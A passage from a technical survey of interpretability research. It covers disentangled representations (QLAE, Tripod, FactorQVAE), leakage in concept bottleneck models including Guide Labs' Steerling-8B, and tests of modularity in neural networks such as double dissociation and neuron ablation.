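The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). Because u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density of u₁ and u₂ has the same form, so they too are independent standard normal variables. A decoder that takes u₁ and u₂ and starts by undoing the rotation generates each image as often as the original decoder does, so the original pair of variables can't be identified from the images, however many there are. But each new variable mixes both factors. Raising u₁ by 1 makes the object 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units dimmer.

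A plain rotation is detectable for some other distributions. If size and brightness were uniformly distributed, their values would fill a square, and rotation would turn it into a diamond. But stretching each variable until its distribution is normal, rotating, and then reversing the stretching restores the square with the factors mixed. The theorem states that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every variable and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

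Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit if the method's inductive biases happen to fit. The β-VAE has such a bias because it adds noise to each variable separately. Suppose good reconstruction needs a noise level of 0.1 for size, while 0.5 is low enough for brightness. If each variable follows a standard normal distribution across the whole dataset, its average KL penalty is −ln σ, where σ is its noise level, so the two penalties total about 3.0. With rotated variables, the smallest total penalty that records size as precisely is 4.6, with a noise level of 0.1 on both. The β-VAE therefore favours the separate variables. If both factors needed the same precision, the totals would be equal and it would favour neither arrangement.

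Such preferences proved unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on each of seven datasets. Method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no dependable way to pick out the good runs without labels, and no reliable sign that disentangled states let a later classifier learn from fewer examples.

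### Information that singles out one answer

The factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine them, usually up to order and scale. In the size and brightness example, extra information can rule out the rotated variables.

| Extra information | Original variables | Rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: the true size for some images | z₁ matches the size exactly | u₁ and u₂ each have a correlation of 0.71 with it |
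| Paired examples: two images that differ only in brightness | (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ in one number | (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0) differ in both |
| A changed environment: the variance of brightness rises from 1 to 4 | Still independent | No longer independent (covariance −1.5) |

Ruling out every curved mixture as well requires stronger conditions. Assumptions about the model can also help. For example, if the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed, a classical method called independent component analysis can recover them.

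Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, proved a result that needs no labels or pairs and allows correlated factors. It has four conditions:

- The factors are continuous, and their possible combinations form one connected region.
- The map from factors to images is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The density of the factors jumps abruptly at certain values of each factor, and these values don't depend on the other factors.
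- These jumps form a grid, which must meet a further technical condition, and there are no other jumps.

Suppose objects abruptly become much rarer below a size of 0.5, whatever their brightness, and below a brightness of 0.3, whatever their size. A smooth map can bend these two borders but can't erase them. In the rotated variables the borders run diagonally, so a method that requires borders parallel to the axes rejects those variables. Any smooth, invertible map that passes this test puts every image in the correct cell of the grid, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each scale. This tells us whether an object's size is above 0.5, but not its exact size. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the stretching trick has a kink wherever the density jumps and so isn't smooth.

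The proof assumes perfect knowledge of how the images are distributed. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a practical training penalty called Cliff. Training can fall well short of what the theorem makes possible, even on data that meet the main condition about jumps. On simple artificial data that met it, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. On images of two balls that also met it, the average was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the best rival method.

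### Scoring modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) defined a score between 0 and 1 for each of these properties. The scores for modularity and compactness are calculated from N(i, j), the fraction of the information about factor i that variable j carries on its own.

- Modularity: for each variable, divide its largest fraction by the sum of its fractions, then average over the variables. With F factors, subtract 1/F and divide by 1 − 1/F, so that an even mixture scores 0.
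- Compactness: do the same for each factor, comparing the fractions that different variables carry.
- Explicitness: measure how much a linear model that reads all the variables reduces the uncertainty about each factor, then average over the factors.

The toy network's separate numbers for colour and shape score 1 on modularity, compactness and explicitness. In the rotated state, we can read colour from the first number for only half of the objects, because it is zero for the other half whatever their colour. Each rotated number therefore carries half of the information about colour and half about shape, so modularity and compactness are both 0. Explicitness is still 1, since a linear formula recovers both factors. DCI, an older set of scores, measures the same properties mainly by how much trained predictors rely on each variable.

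### QLAE: a small codebook for each variable

Hsu and colleagues also introduced the quantised-latent autoencoder, or QLAE, which quantises each variable with its own codebook of ten learned numbers. It trains like the VQ-VAE, but with much less weight on the codebook and commitment losses. It also applies unusually strong weight decay, which pulls all the network's weights towards zero and so favours simple functions.

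A grid discourages rotated solutions because they need more values per variable than the codebooks provide. Suppose size and brightness each have ten levels, and each codebook has ten values. If each factor has its own variable, every level gets its own value. Rotated variables depend on the sum and the difference of the two levels, which can each take 19 values, so each codebook has to merge some of them and the decoder loses information.

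The grid alone doesn't prevent every mixture. The encoder could assign the 100 combinations of size and brightness to the 100 grid points in a random order. The decoder would then have to learn the meaning of each point separately, which is hard to do with small weights. QLAE's average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.63 without strong weight decay, and to 0.68 when all variables shared one codebook. Even so, Hsu and colleagues write that they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

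They tested it on four sets of images: Shapes3D (simple objects in a coloured room), the more complex rendered scenes of Falcor3D and Isaac3D, and MPI3D (photographs of a real robot arm). These are the average scores:

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between variables | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
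| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

QLAE's advantage is mainly in modularity. Every method had twice as many variables as factors, and QLAE often used several for one factor. This lowers compactness but doesn't mix factors together.

### Tripod and FactorQVAE

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) replaced QLAE's learned codebooks with finite scalar quantisation, using 12 fixed levels per variable, and added two penalties. The first discourages statistical dependence between the variables. The second discourages variables from changing each other's effects on the image, as measured by the decoder's mixed second derivatives. If a pixel's value is z₁², its mixed derivative with respect to z₁ and z₂ is 0. In the rotated variables, the same pixel is (u₁ + u₂)²/2 and the mixed derivative is 1. A network could shrink the second penalty just by scaling up its variables,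 so Tripod divides it by a measure of the decoder's total curvature.

On the same four datasets, Tripod's average modularity was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for QLAE and 0.62 for β-TCVAE. Its compactness was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for QLAE. Combining earlier versions of the three components gave a modularity of 0.68, the same as QLAE. Using 144 levels instead of 12 reduced Tripod's modularity to 0.56, a bigger drop than removing either penalty caused, so the coarse grid appears to matter most. The derivative penalty makes each training step take about 2.5 times as long.

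*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) introduces FactorQVAE, which goes back to a single codebook of 64 numbers shared by all variables, because factors differ in how many values they have. Isaac3D, for example, has six lighting directions but only four wall colours, and FactorQVAE used more of the codebook for lighting direction. The method also penalises dependence between variables. A second network learns to tell real hidden states from shuffled ones, in which each variable comes from a different image, and the autoencoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

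On Shapes3D, this penalty raised modularity from 0.69 to 0.84, while QLAE scored 0.71. But QLAE scored higher on the DCI version of modularity, with 0.91 to FactorQVAE's 0.86, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which score is used.

The results for QLAE also vary greatly from paper to paper, even with the same modularity score:

| Dataset | QLAE in its own paper | QLAE in the Tripod paper | QLAE in the FactorQVAE paper |
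|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

These gaps are larger than any lead Tripod or FactorQVAE had over QLAE on these datasets. The three groups used different networks and settings. Baykal and colleagues, for instance, gave QLAE codebooks of 16 values instead of ten. Because of such differences, Tripod's 0.78 is hard to compare with the 0.76 in the original QLAE paper.

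These results also relied on labels. For Tripod and its rivals, Hsu and colleagues reported the point in each training run where modularity was highest, and finding that point requires labels. Barin Pacela and colleagues used labels to choose Cliff's settings on Shapes3D. The networks train without labels, but a user who has none could not repeat these selections.

### From rendered scenes to natural data

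The benchmarks suit these methods unusually well because the underlying factors are independent, take a limited number of values and determine each image almost completely. In the QLAE paper, Hsu and colleagues raise the concern that they may have fitted their method to such benchmarks. They also trained their models on each full dataset and scored them on images from it, so the scores don't measure performance on new kinds of scene.

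Scores are lower on photographs, even in a controlled setting. Tripod's modularity was 0.94 on Shapes3D but 0.64 on MPI3D, where the robot arm moves through known positions and only seven factors vary. Baykal and colleagues conclude that neither FactorQVAE nor earlier methods reach an acceptable level on MPI3D. They suspect that real factors depend on one another in ways the methods don't allow for.

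Barin-Pacela and colleagues give everyday examples of such dependence. Bananas tend to be yellow, and camels tend to stand on sand. If a network correctly recorded animal and background in separate variables, those variables would be correlated, and a penalty on dependence would push the network away from this correct answer.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the range of tests but not closed the gap. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) still relies on Cars3D, Shapes3D and a simplified MPI3D for its main scores. It adds photographs of celebrities' faces, but can check only the attributes that people have annotated. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) provides six datasets of video, audio and time series with several factors each. Earlier work on sequences had mostly just separated what changes over time from what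 doesn't. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) includes biological data, but it aims to isolate the structure that stays the same across conditions rather than give each factor its own variable.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) divides methods into those with theoretical guarantees, which work only on simple datasets, and those that perform well without guarantees. Its own method is in the second group, and it assumes that someone already knows which factors to separate.

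These experiments are very weak evidence about language models. Hsu and colleagues tested Tripod only on images because, apart from toy problems, they knew of no other kind of data with labels that completely explain each example. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a paragraph of text, and changing one often changes others. Translating a joke into French, for example, may change its length and tone and stop it being funny. The scale is also very different. Isaac3D has nine factors, so QLAE used 18 variables for it, whereas a language model that relies on superposition would need a much wider hidden state to give every feature its own variable.

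## Can the internal variables be tied to named concepts?

When an unsupervised method gives each factor its own variable, someone still has to work out which factor each variable represents. Researchers can avoid this step by choosing named concepts first and training one variable to represent each. A concept bottleneck is a layer of such variables, and the network computes its prediction only from that layer.

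### From image to concepts to label

Koh and colleagues set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network predicts concepts that people have labelled in advance, and a second predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. They tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying bird species.

Suppose a model grades a knee from three concepts using a linear output layer, which multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds the results.

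| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Hardened bone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Severity | | | 1.6 |

A radiologist who sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed can change 0.2 to 1, which raises the severity to 3.2 without retraining. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models substantially more accurate.

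Training uses a concept loss, which compares the predicted concepts with human annotations, and a label loss, which compares the final answer with the true one. If all three signs are present and the true severity is 3, the concept loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 = 2.23, and the label loss, a squared error, is 1.96.

The concept network and the output layer can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained concept network. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the label loss plus a multiple of the concept loss. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports qualitatively similar results for independent and joint training when people correct concepts by hand.

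### How a named variable carries unnamed information

Leakage means that a concept's value contains information about something other than the named concept. Suppose swelling also makes a knee worse but isn't one of the concepts. A jointly trained network could output 0.05 for "bone spurs" when a knee has neither spurs nor swelling, and 0.25 when it has only swelling. Both values round to "no", and the concept loss rises only from 0.05 to 0.29. If the output layer gives bone spurs a weight of 5, the difference adds a full point of severity, which a radiologist would attribute to bone spurs that the knee doesn't have.

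*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the list of yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the list of predicted probabilities, y the answer, and H the remaining uncertainty. If swelling alone decides between two equally likely grades, and the probabilities show whether swelling is present, the leakage is 1 bit.

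Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) with a network that learned two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using the first network's output. If all ten digits are equally common, yes-or-no answers settle this for a fifth of the images, and guessing on the rest gives 60% accuracy at best. The network's predicted probabilities contained much more information about the digits than the yes-or-no answers did. Leakage also occurred with concepts unrelated to the task, and it grew with the number of random concepts.

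Concept probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts themselves because each one reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". On a plane, you can locate a point exactly if you know its distance from each of two crossing lines and which side of each it is on, whatever the lines stand for. Similarly, enough concept probabilities can locate an image among all the others, and a later model can use that location to predict almost anything about the image.

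High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a better check. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer and trains a simple classifier on only the weakest ones. If the classifier does better with predicted concepts than with true labels, the predicted concepts leak.

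A variable may also respond to the wrong part of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. The tracing methods it used explain a network after training, so they could be wrong too.

### Remedies for leakage

The most direct remedy for information leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the output layer. The output layer then can't use the difference between 0.05 and 0.25, but it also loses the network's uncertainty about each concept. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) rounds the concepts and also replaces the trained output layer with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. It proves that only the concepts that distinguish two classes can then affect the choice between them. If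 one class has no concept of its own, the model may be unable to tell the two apart.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested three less drastic remedies: sequential training, extra unnamed variables to absorb the remaining information, and a method that removes correlations between concepts. None prevented leakage completely. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another approach that learns how well inputs, concepts and answers fit together, and reports that it reduces leakage and improves predictions.

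Extra unnamed variables raise a further problem, because the model can base its predictions on them instead of the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such side channels as leakage, but notes that removing them can make the model much less accurate. If the named concepts don't contain everything the task requires, a designer has to accept either lower accuracy or predictions that depend partly on unnamed variables.

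### Atlas: labels for a trillion tokens

Choosing the concepts is harder for a language model, because no short list is enough to predict ordinary text. The company Guide Labs attempted it with Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

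In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how they built Steerling-8B. They work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results because its platform, presented in *Introducing Clarity* (2026), runs on the model.

The model needed labelled text on an enormous scale, so the team built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in four steps:

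1. It cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of 150 to 256 tokens. An existing language model gives each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques".
2. It sorts the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discards about 17,000 clusters whose tags don't belong together.
3. A language model names each remaining cluster, and Atlas merges near-duplicates. With short extra lists for tone, demographic references and alignment topics, this gives 33,732 concepts.
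4. A smaller model learns to assign these concepts and labels about 11 billion chunks of training text.

The labels are rough. On new text, a language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

The team also asked people whether the names made sense. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people, typically about three per list, tried to name the lists without seeing Atlas's names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated different names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people scored 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72.

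This is good evidence that a language model can name a cluster of words. But 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the vocabulary, and the raters may have lacked the expertise that some topics required. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't validate each concept. The study also used only labelled text, so it can't show that Steerling's internal variables match their names.

### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

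Just before its output layer, Steerling splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a sum over the Atlas concepts. Each concept has a learned direction, which the model multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active the concept is. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 additional concepts that have no labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, the model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones for each token.

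The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word splits exactly into the same parts. Suppose the state has two numbers, and the model scores the word "goal" by doubling the first number and adding the second.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football", 0.5 × (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| An unknown concept, 0.6 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |
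| Residual | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| Hidden state | (1.3, 1.0) | 3.6 |

Training combines four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens.
- The concept loss checks the known concepts against the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
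- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of the state after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts.

The model calculates the residual by subtraction, so the parts would add up exactly whatever directions the concepts had, and the exact split is not evidence that the names are right. If we gave "football" the arbitrary direction (0, 2), its contribution would be 1.0, the residual's would be 2.0, and the total would still be 3.6. To make the model rely on the concepts, training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

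*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without the residual, in which every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. When the team later tested both designs in a smaller model, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. They therefore kept the residual, so information in the finished model can bypass the concepts through a component that has no named meaning.

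### How much do the names explain?

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of each score by ignoring plus and minus signs. In the "goal" example, the known and unknown concepts contribute 2.6 out of 3.6, or 72%.

| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown concepts together | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
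| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between names and favoured words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The first row combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. If "football" contributed 0.6 and the unknown concept 2.0, the share would still be 72%. Given these percentages, the named concepts could explain most of Steerling's predictions or very little of them.

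In one experiment, compressing the unknown concepts' directions in a smaller model to save memory reduced the combined share from about 90% to 80%, which suggests that the unknown concepts matter a great deal.

Ignoring signs can also make the share misleading. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 4.9, and the residual adds 1. The known and unknown concepts together have a 91% share, but they nearly cancel out, so the residual supplies 1.0 of the final 1.1.

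A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without the residual, by contrast, did harm. The removal test is better evidence than the percentages, but it also groups known and unknown concepts together. Removing only the unknown concepts would show how much of the model's performance the named ones can account for.

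People can also name the unknown concepts after training by looking at the words each one makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These names are guesses about a finished network, much like the names people give to the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. On an automatic measure of coherence, most unknown concepts scored 0.20–0.30 and most known ones 0.35–0.45.

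The known concepts follow their labels to some extent. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting them in new text, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of this, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. Atlas assigns about eight concepts to a chunk, so a model that gave all 33,732 the same small probability would also score about 0.002. A language model gave a score of 3.8 out of 5 for how well the words that known concepts favour match the concepts' names, where 4 means a good match with some noise.

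Leakage also remains possible. Early in training, the team often replaced the predicted concepts with the Atlas labels, partly to keep the model from encoding extra information in them to reduce the language loss. By the end, the output layer used only predicted values, as in the digit experiments where leakage occurred. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The split would correctly show how much the variable affects a word, but the name would describe only part of what the variable encodes. None of their four interpretability measures tests for this directly.

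### What the structure costs

Madsen and colleagues say that the concept layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. They trained models of different sizes with and without it, both as ordinary next-token predictors and as models that fill in hidden tokens. With ten times the computation, loss fell by about 11% for the fill-in models without the concept layer and about 15% for those with it. For next-token predictors, the figures were 13% and 15%.

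These results show no sign that the penalty grows as models get larger. But the team points out that the faster improvement is partly an artefact, because the same concept library holds back a small model more than a large one. The library makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

The experiments also cover a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and the paper has no version of it without concepts for comparison. The trend from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

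Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with open models that used 2 to 16 times more computation. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
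| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about six points below its peers' average of 57.8, which the paper describes as within roughly 10%. After instruction tuning, it is 18 to 22 points behind LLaMA3, LLaDA and OLMo 2. LLaDA is the closest match in design because it also fills in hidden tokens. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using concepts and how much comes from less training or mistakes in the training recipe. For example, the team reports that hiding too many tokens late in pretraining damaged the model's knowledge, and that the data contained too little mathematics and code.

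### Steering with a named concept

If a variable has the right name, increasing it should bring the named topic into the text. Madsen and colleagues steered Steerling by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state from a chosen layer onwards. They tested 72 random concepts and had a language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. They combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

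| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, since the topics hardly ever appeared without it. But it makes the text worse, and even after further training it scored slightly lower overall than the weaker pretrained model did with a simple prompt.

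The pretrained model also failed to activate roughly a third of the concepts at any steering strength, so training a variable to detect a concept was not enough to make it a reliable control for that concept. The team therefore introduced short training phases to make the model respond to added directions. In a smaller trial, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed benchmark scores.

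### Evidence from outside the company

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The steering results show that the concepts have at least some causal effect, because adding a concept's direction changes the text. It remains plausible that the named concepts affect the model's choice of topic while unnamed ones determine most of its other decisions.

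In experiments on common language models, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. A direction with one name may therefore have several effects. This matters for steering, because the added direction passes through nonlinear layers before Steerling's final split. The split itself isn't undermined, because doubling a concept's activation there doubles its contribution.

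*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested Steerling by setting its known concepts to chosen values, and applied other methods to an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that such methods cannot correct a language model's errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The study describes all of Steerling's known concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the Atlas library concerns medicine, so it had far fewer relevant concepts to adjust than it suggests. Its conclusion is compatible with Guide Labs' results, because making a text mention a topic is much easier than correcting a wrong answer.

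## Do ordinary networks become modular on their own?

Engineers add Steerling's concept layer to the network. A network might also divide its work among separate parts during ordinary training, if that reduces its errors. Noticing that some neurons are more active on some inputs is not enough to find such parts.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists test whether two functions have separate parts by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only the first function and damage to part B harms only the second. Both results are needed. If damage to part A harms arithmetic but not spelling, arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill, and any damage might harm it first.

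The toy network that tracks an object's colour and shape shows how testing neurons one at a time can miss separate parts. In its rotated state, a red ball is represented as (1.41, 0) and a red cube as (0, 1.41). Setting the first neuron to zero erases both the colour and the shape of the red ball but doesn't change the representation of the red cube.

| Set to zero | Colour correct | Shape correct |
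|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| First neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Second neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Colour direction | 50% | 100% |
| Shape direction | 100% | 50% |

Each neuron seems to serve both tasks equally. But if we rotate the state back by 45°, remove the colour number and then undo the rotation, only performance on the colour task drops.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turns this test into a score, the double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. The toy neurons score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the directions score 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which is a perfect score here because guessing is right half the time.

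### Separate parts that nobody reuses

Early studies looked for clusters of neurons that were strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to neurons outside the cluster, or that had similar activity. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that such clusters need not match functions. The weights perform the computation, and two functions can use different weights even when they pass through the same neuron.

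One method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Training rewards the mask for correct answers on one chosen function and penalises it for every weight it keeps. Ideally, the mask keeps only the weights needed for that function.

In one experiment, a network added two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Removing the first pair's weights cut accuracy on that pair to 20% but left the second at 94%. Removing the second pair's weights cut accuracy on that pair to 21% but left the first at 92%. In a recurrent network, the separation was almost complete. These results show a clear double dissociation, but both sets of weights do addition, so the network had learned the same function twice.

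Another network added and multiplied numbers using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where numbers enter and leave a network than on what it does with them. They suspect routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse one adder, a network must bring numbers to it from different places in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, designers supply a router.

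The same weakness appeared in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. After the networks had learned every combination, the researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" never appeared with other words. In one network, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move, and accuracy on the combinations fell sharply. If the network had applied one general rule for "twice" to every verb, the mask should have kept the weights for that rule, since the examples still included other verbs with "twice".

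These networks specialised but did not reuse what they had learned. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove a function, but it won't be enough for one who wants to combine old functions in new ways.

### Neurons for languages, but not for subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for specialised neurons in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' MLPs have 939,008 neurons in total. For each neuron, they measured the average activation, ignoring sign, in each of four domains, then divided the largest average by the sum of all four. A neuron with no preference scores 25%. One that averages 0.9 on Chinese and 0.2 on each of the other three domains scores 60%, the threshold they chose for strong selectivity.

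They ran this test once with four groups of academic subjects and once with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They switched off the 2% of neurons most specific to each domain and measured the damage to all four, giving a table called a damage matrix. If the domains have separate neurons, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, where the switched-off neurons match the tested domain. The table below gives averages, after subtracting the damage from switching off the same number of random neurons.

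| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above 60% | none | 0.65–1.14% |
| Damage to the matching domain | 12–18 points of accuracy | 1.82–3.37 nats |
| Damage to the other domains | 3–8 points of accuracy | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

Removing Mistral's Chinese neurons increased its prediction error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English. Each extra nat means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability, so the increase on Chinese made the correct token about 5,000 times less probable.

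The languages and code therefore pass the double dissociation test at the level of neurons. But the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, which produce the model's next word. The damage may come mostly from losing the ability to write Chinese, and it doesn't show that a separate part of the model interprets Chinese text.

No neuron reached 60% for a subject, although a linear probe could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. Removing a subject's neurons hurt that subject more on average, by a ratio of up to 2.4, so Armstrong and colleagues' description of the subject damage matrices as flat slightly overstates the result. The languages and subjects had different measures of damage, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, but none of the subject results resemble the separation between Chinese and English.

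The researchers attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use largely different tokens, so training on one barely changes the weights used for the other, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on differently divided text.

They also gave the damaged models 150 school mathematics problems, written in English.

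| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons lowered the mathematics score by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones did. This effect is large and appears in all three models, though differences of a few points mean little with only 150 problems, and Qwen2.5 even improved after losing random neurons. "Code neurons" is evidently too narrow a name. The label comes from comparing code with ordinary prose in three languages, so it could also cover neurons that handle numbers or step-by-step procedures. Llama's English and Chinese neurons mattered for mathematics too, so its languages are less cleanly separated than the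 damage matrix suggests.

### Rotating the state before removing anything

Saha and colleagues searched for separate parts that don't line up with neurons. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can find separate functions only if they use separate neurons.
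- An orthogonal matrix rotates the state, as in the toy example.
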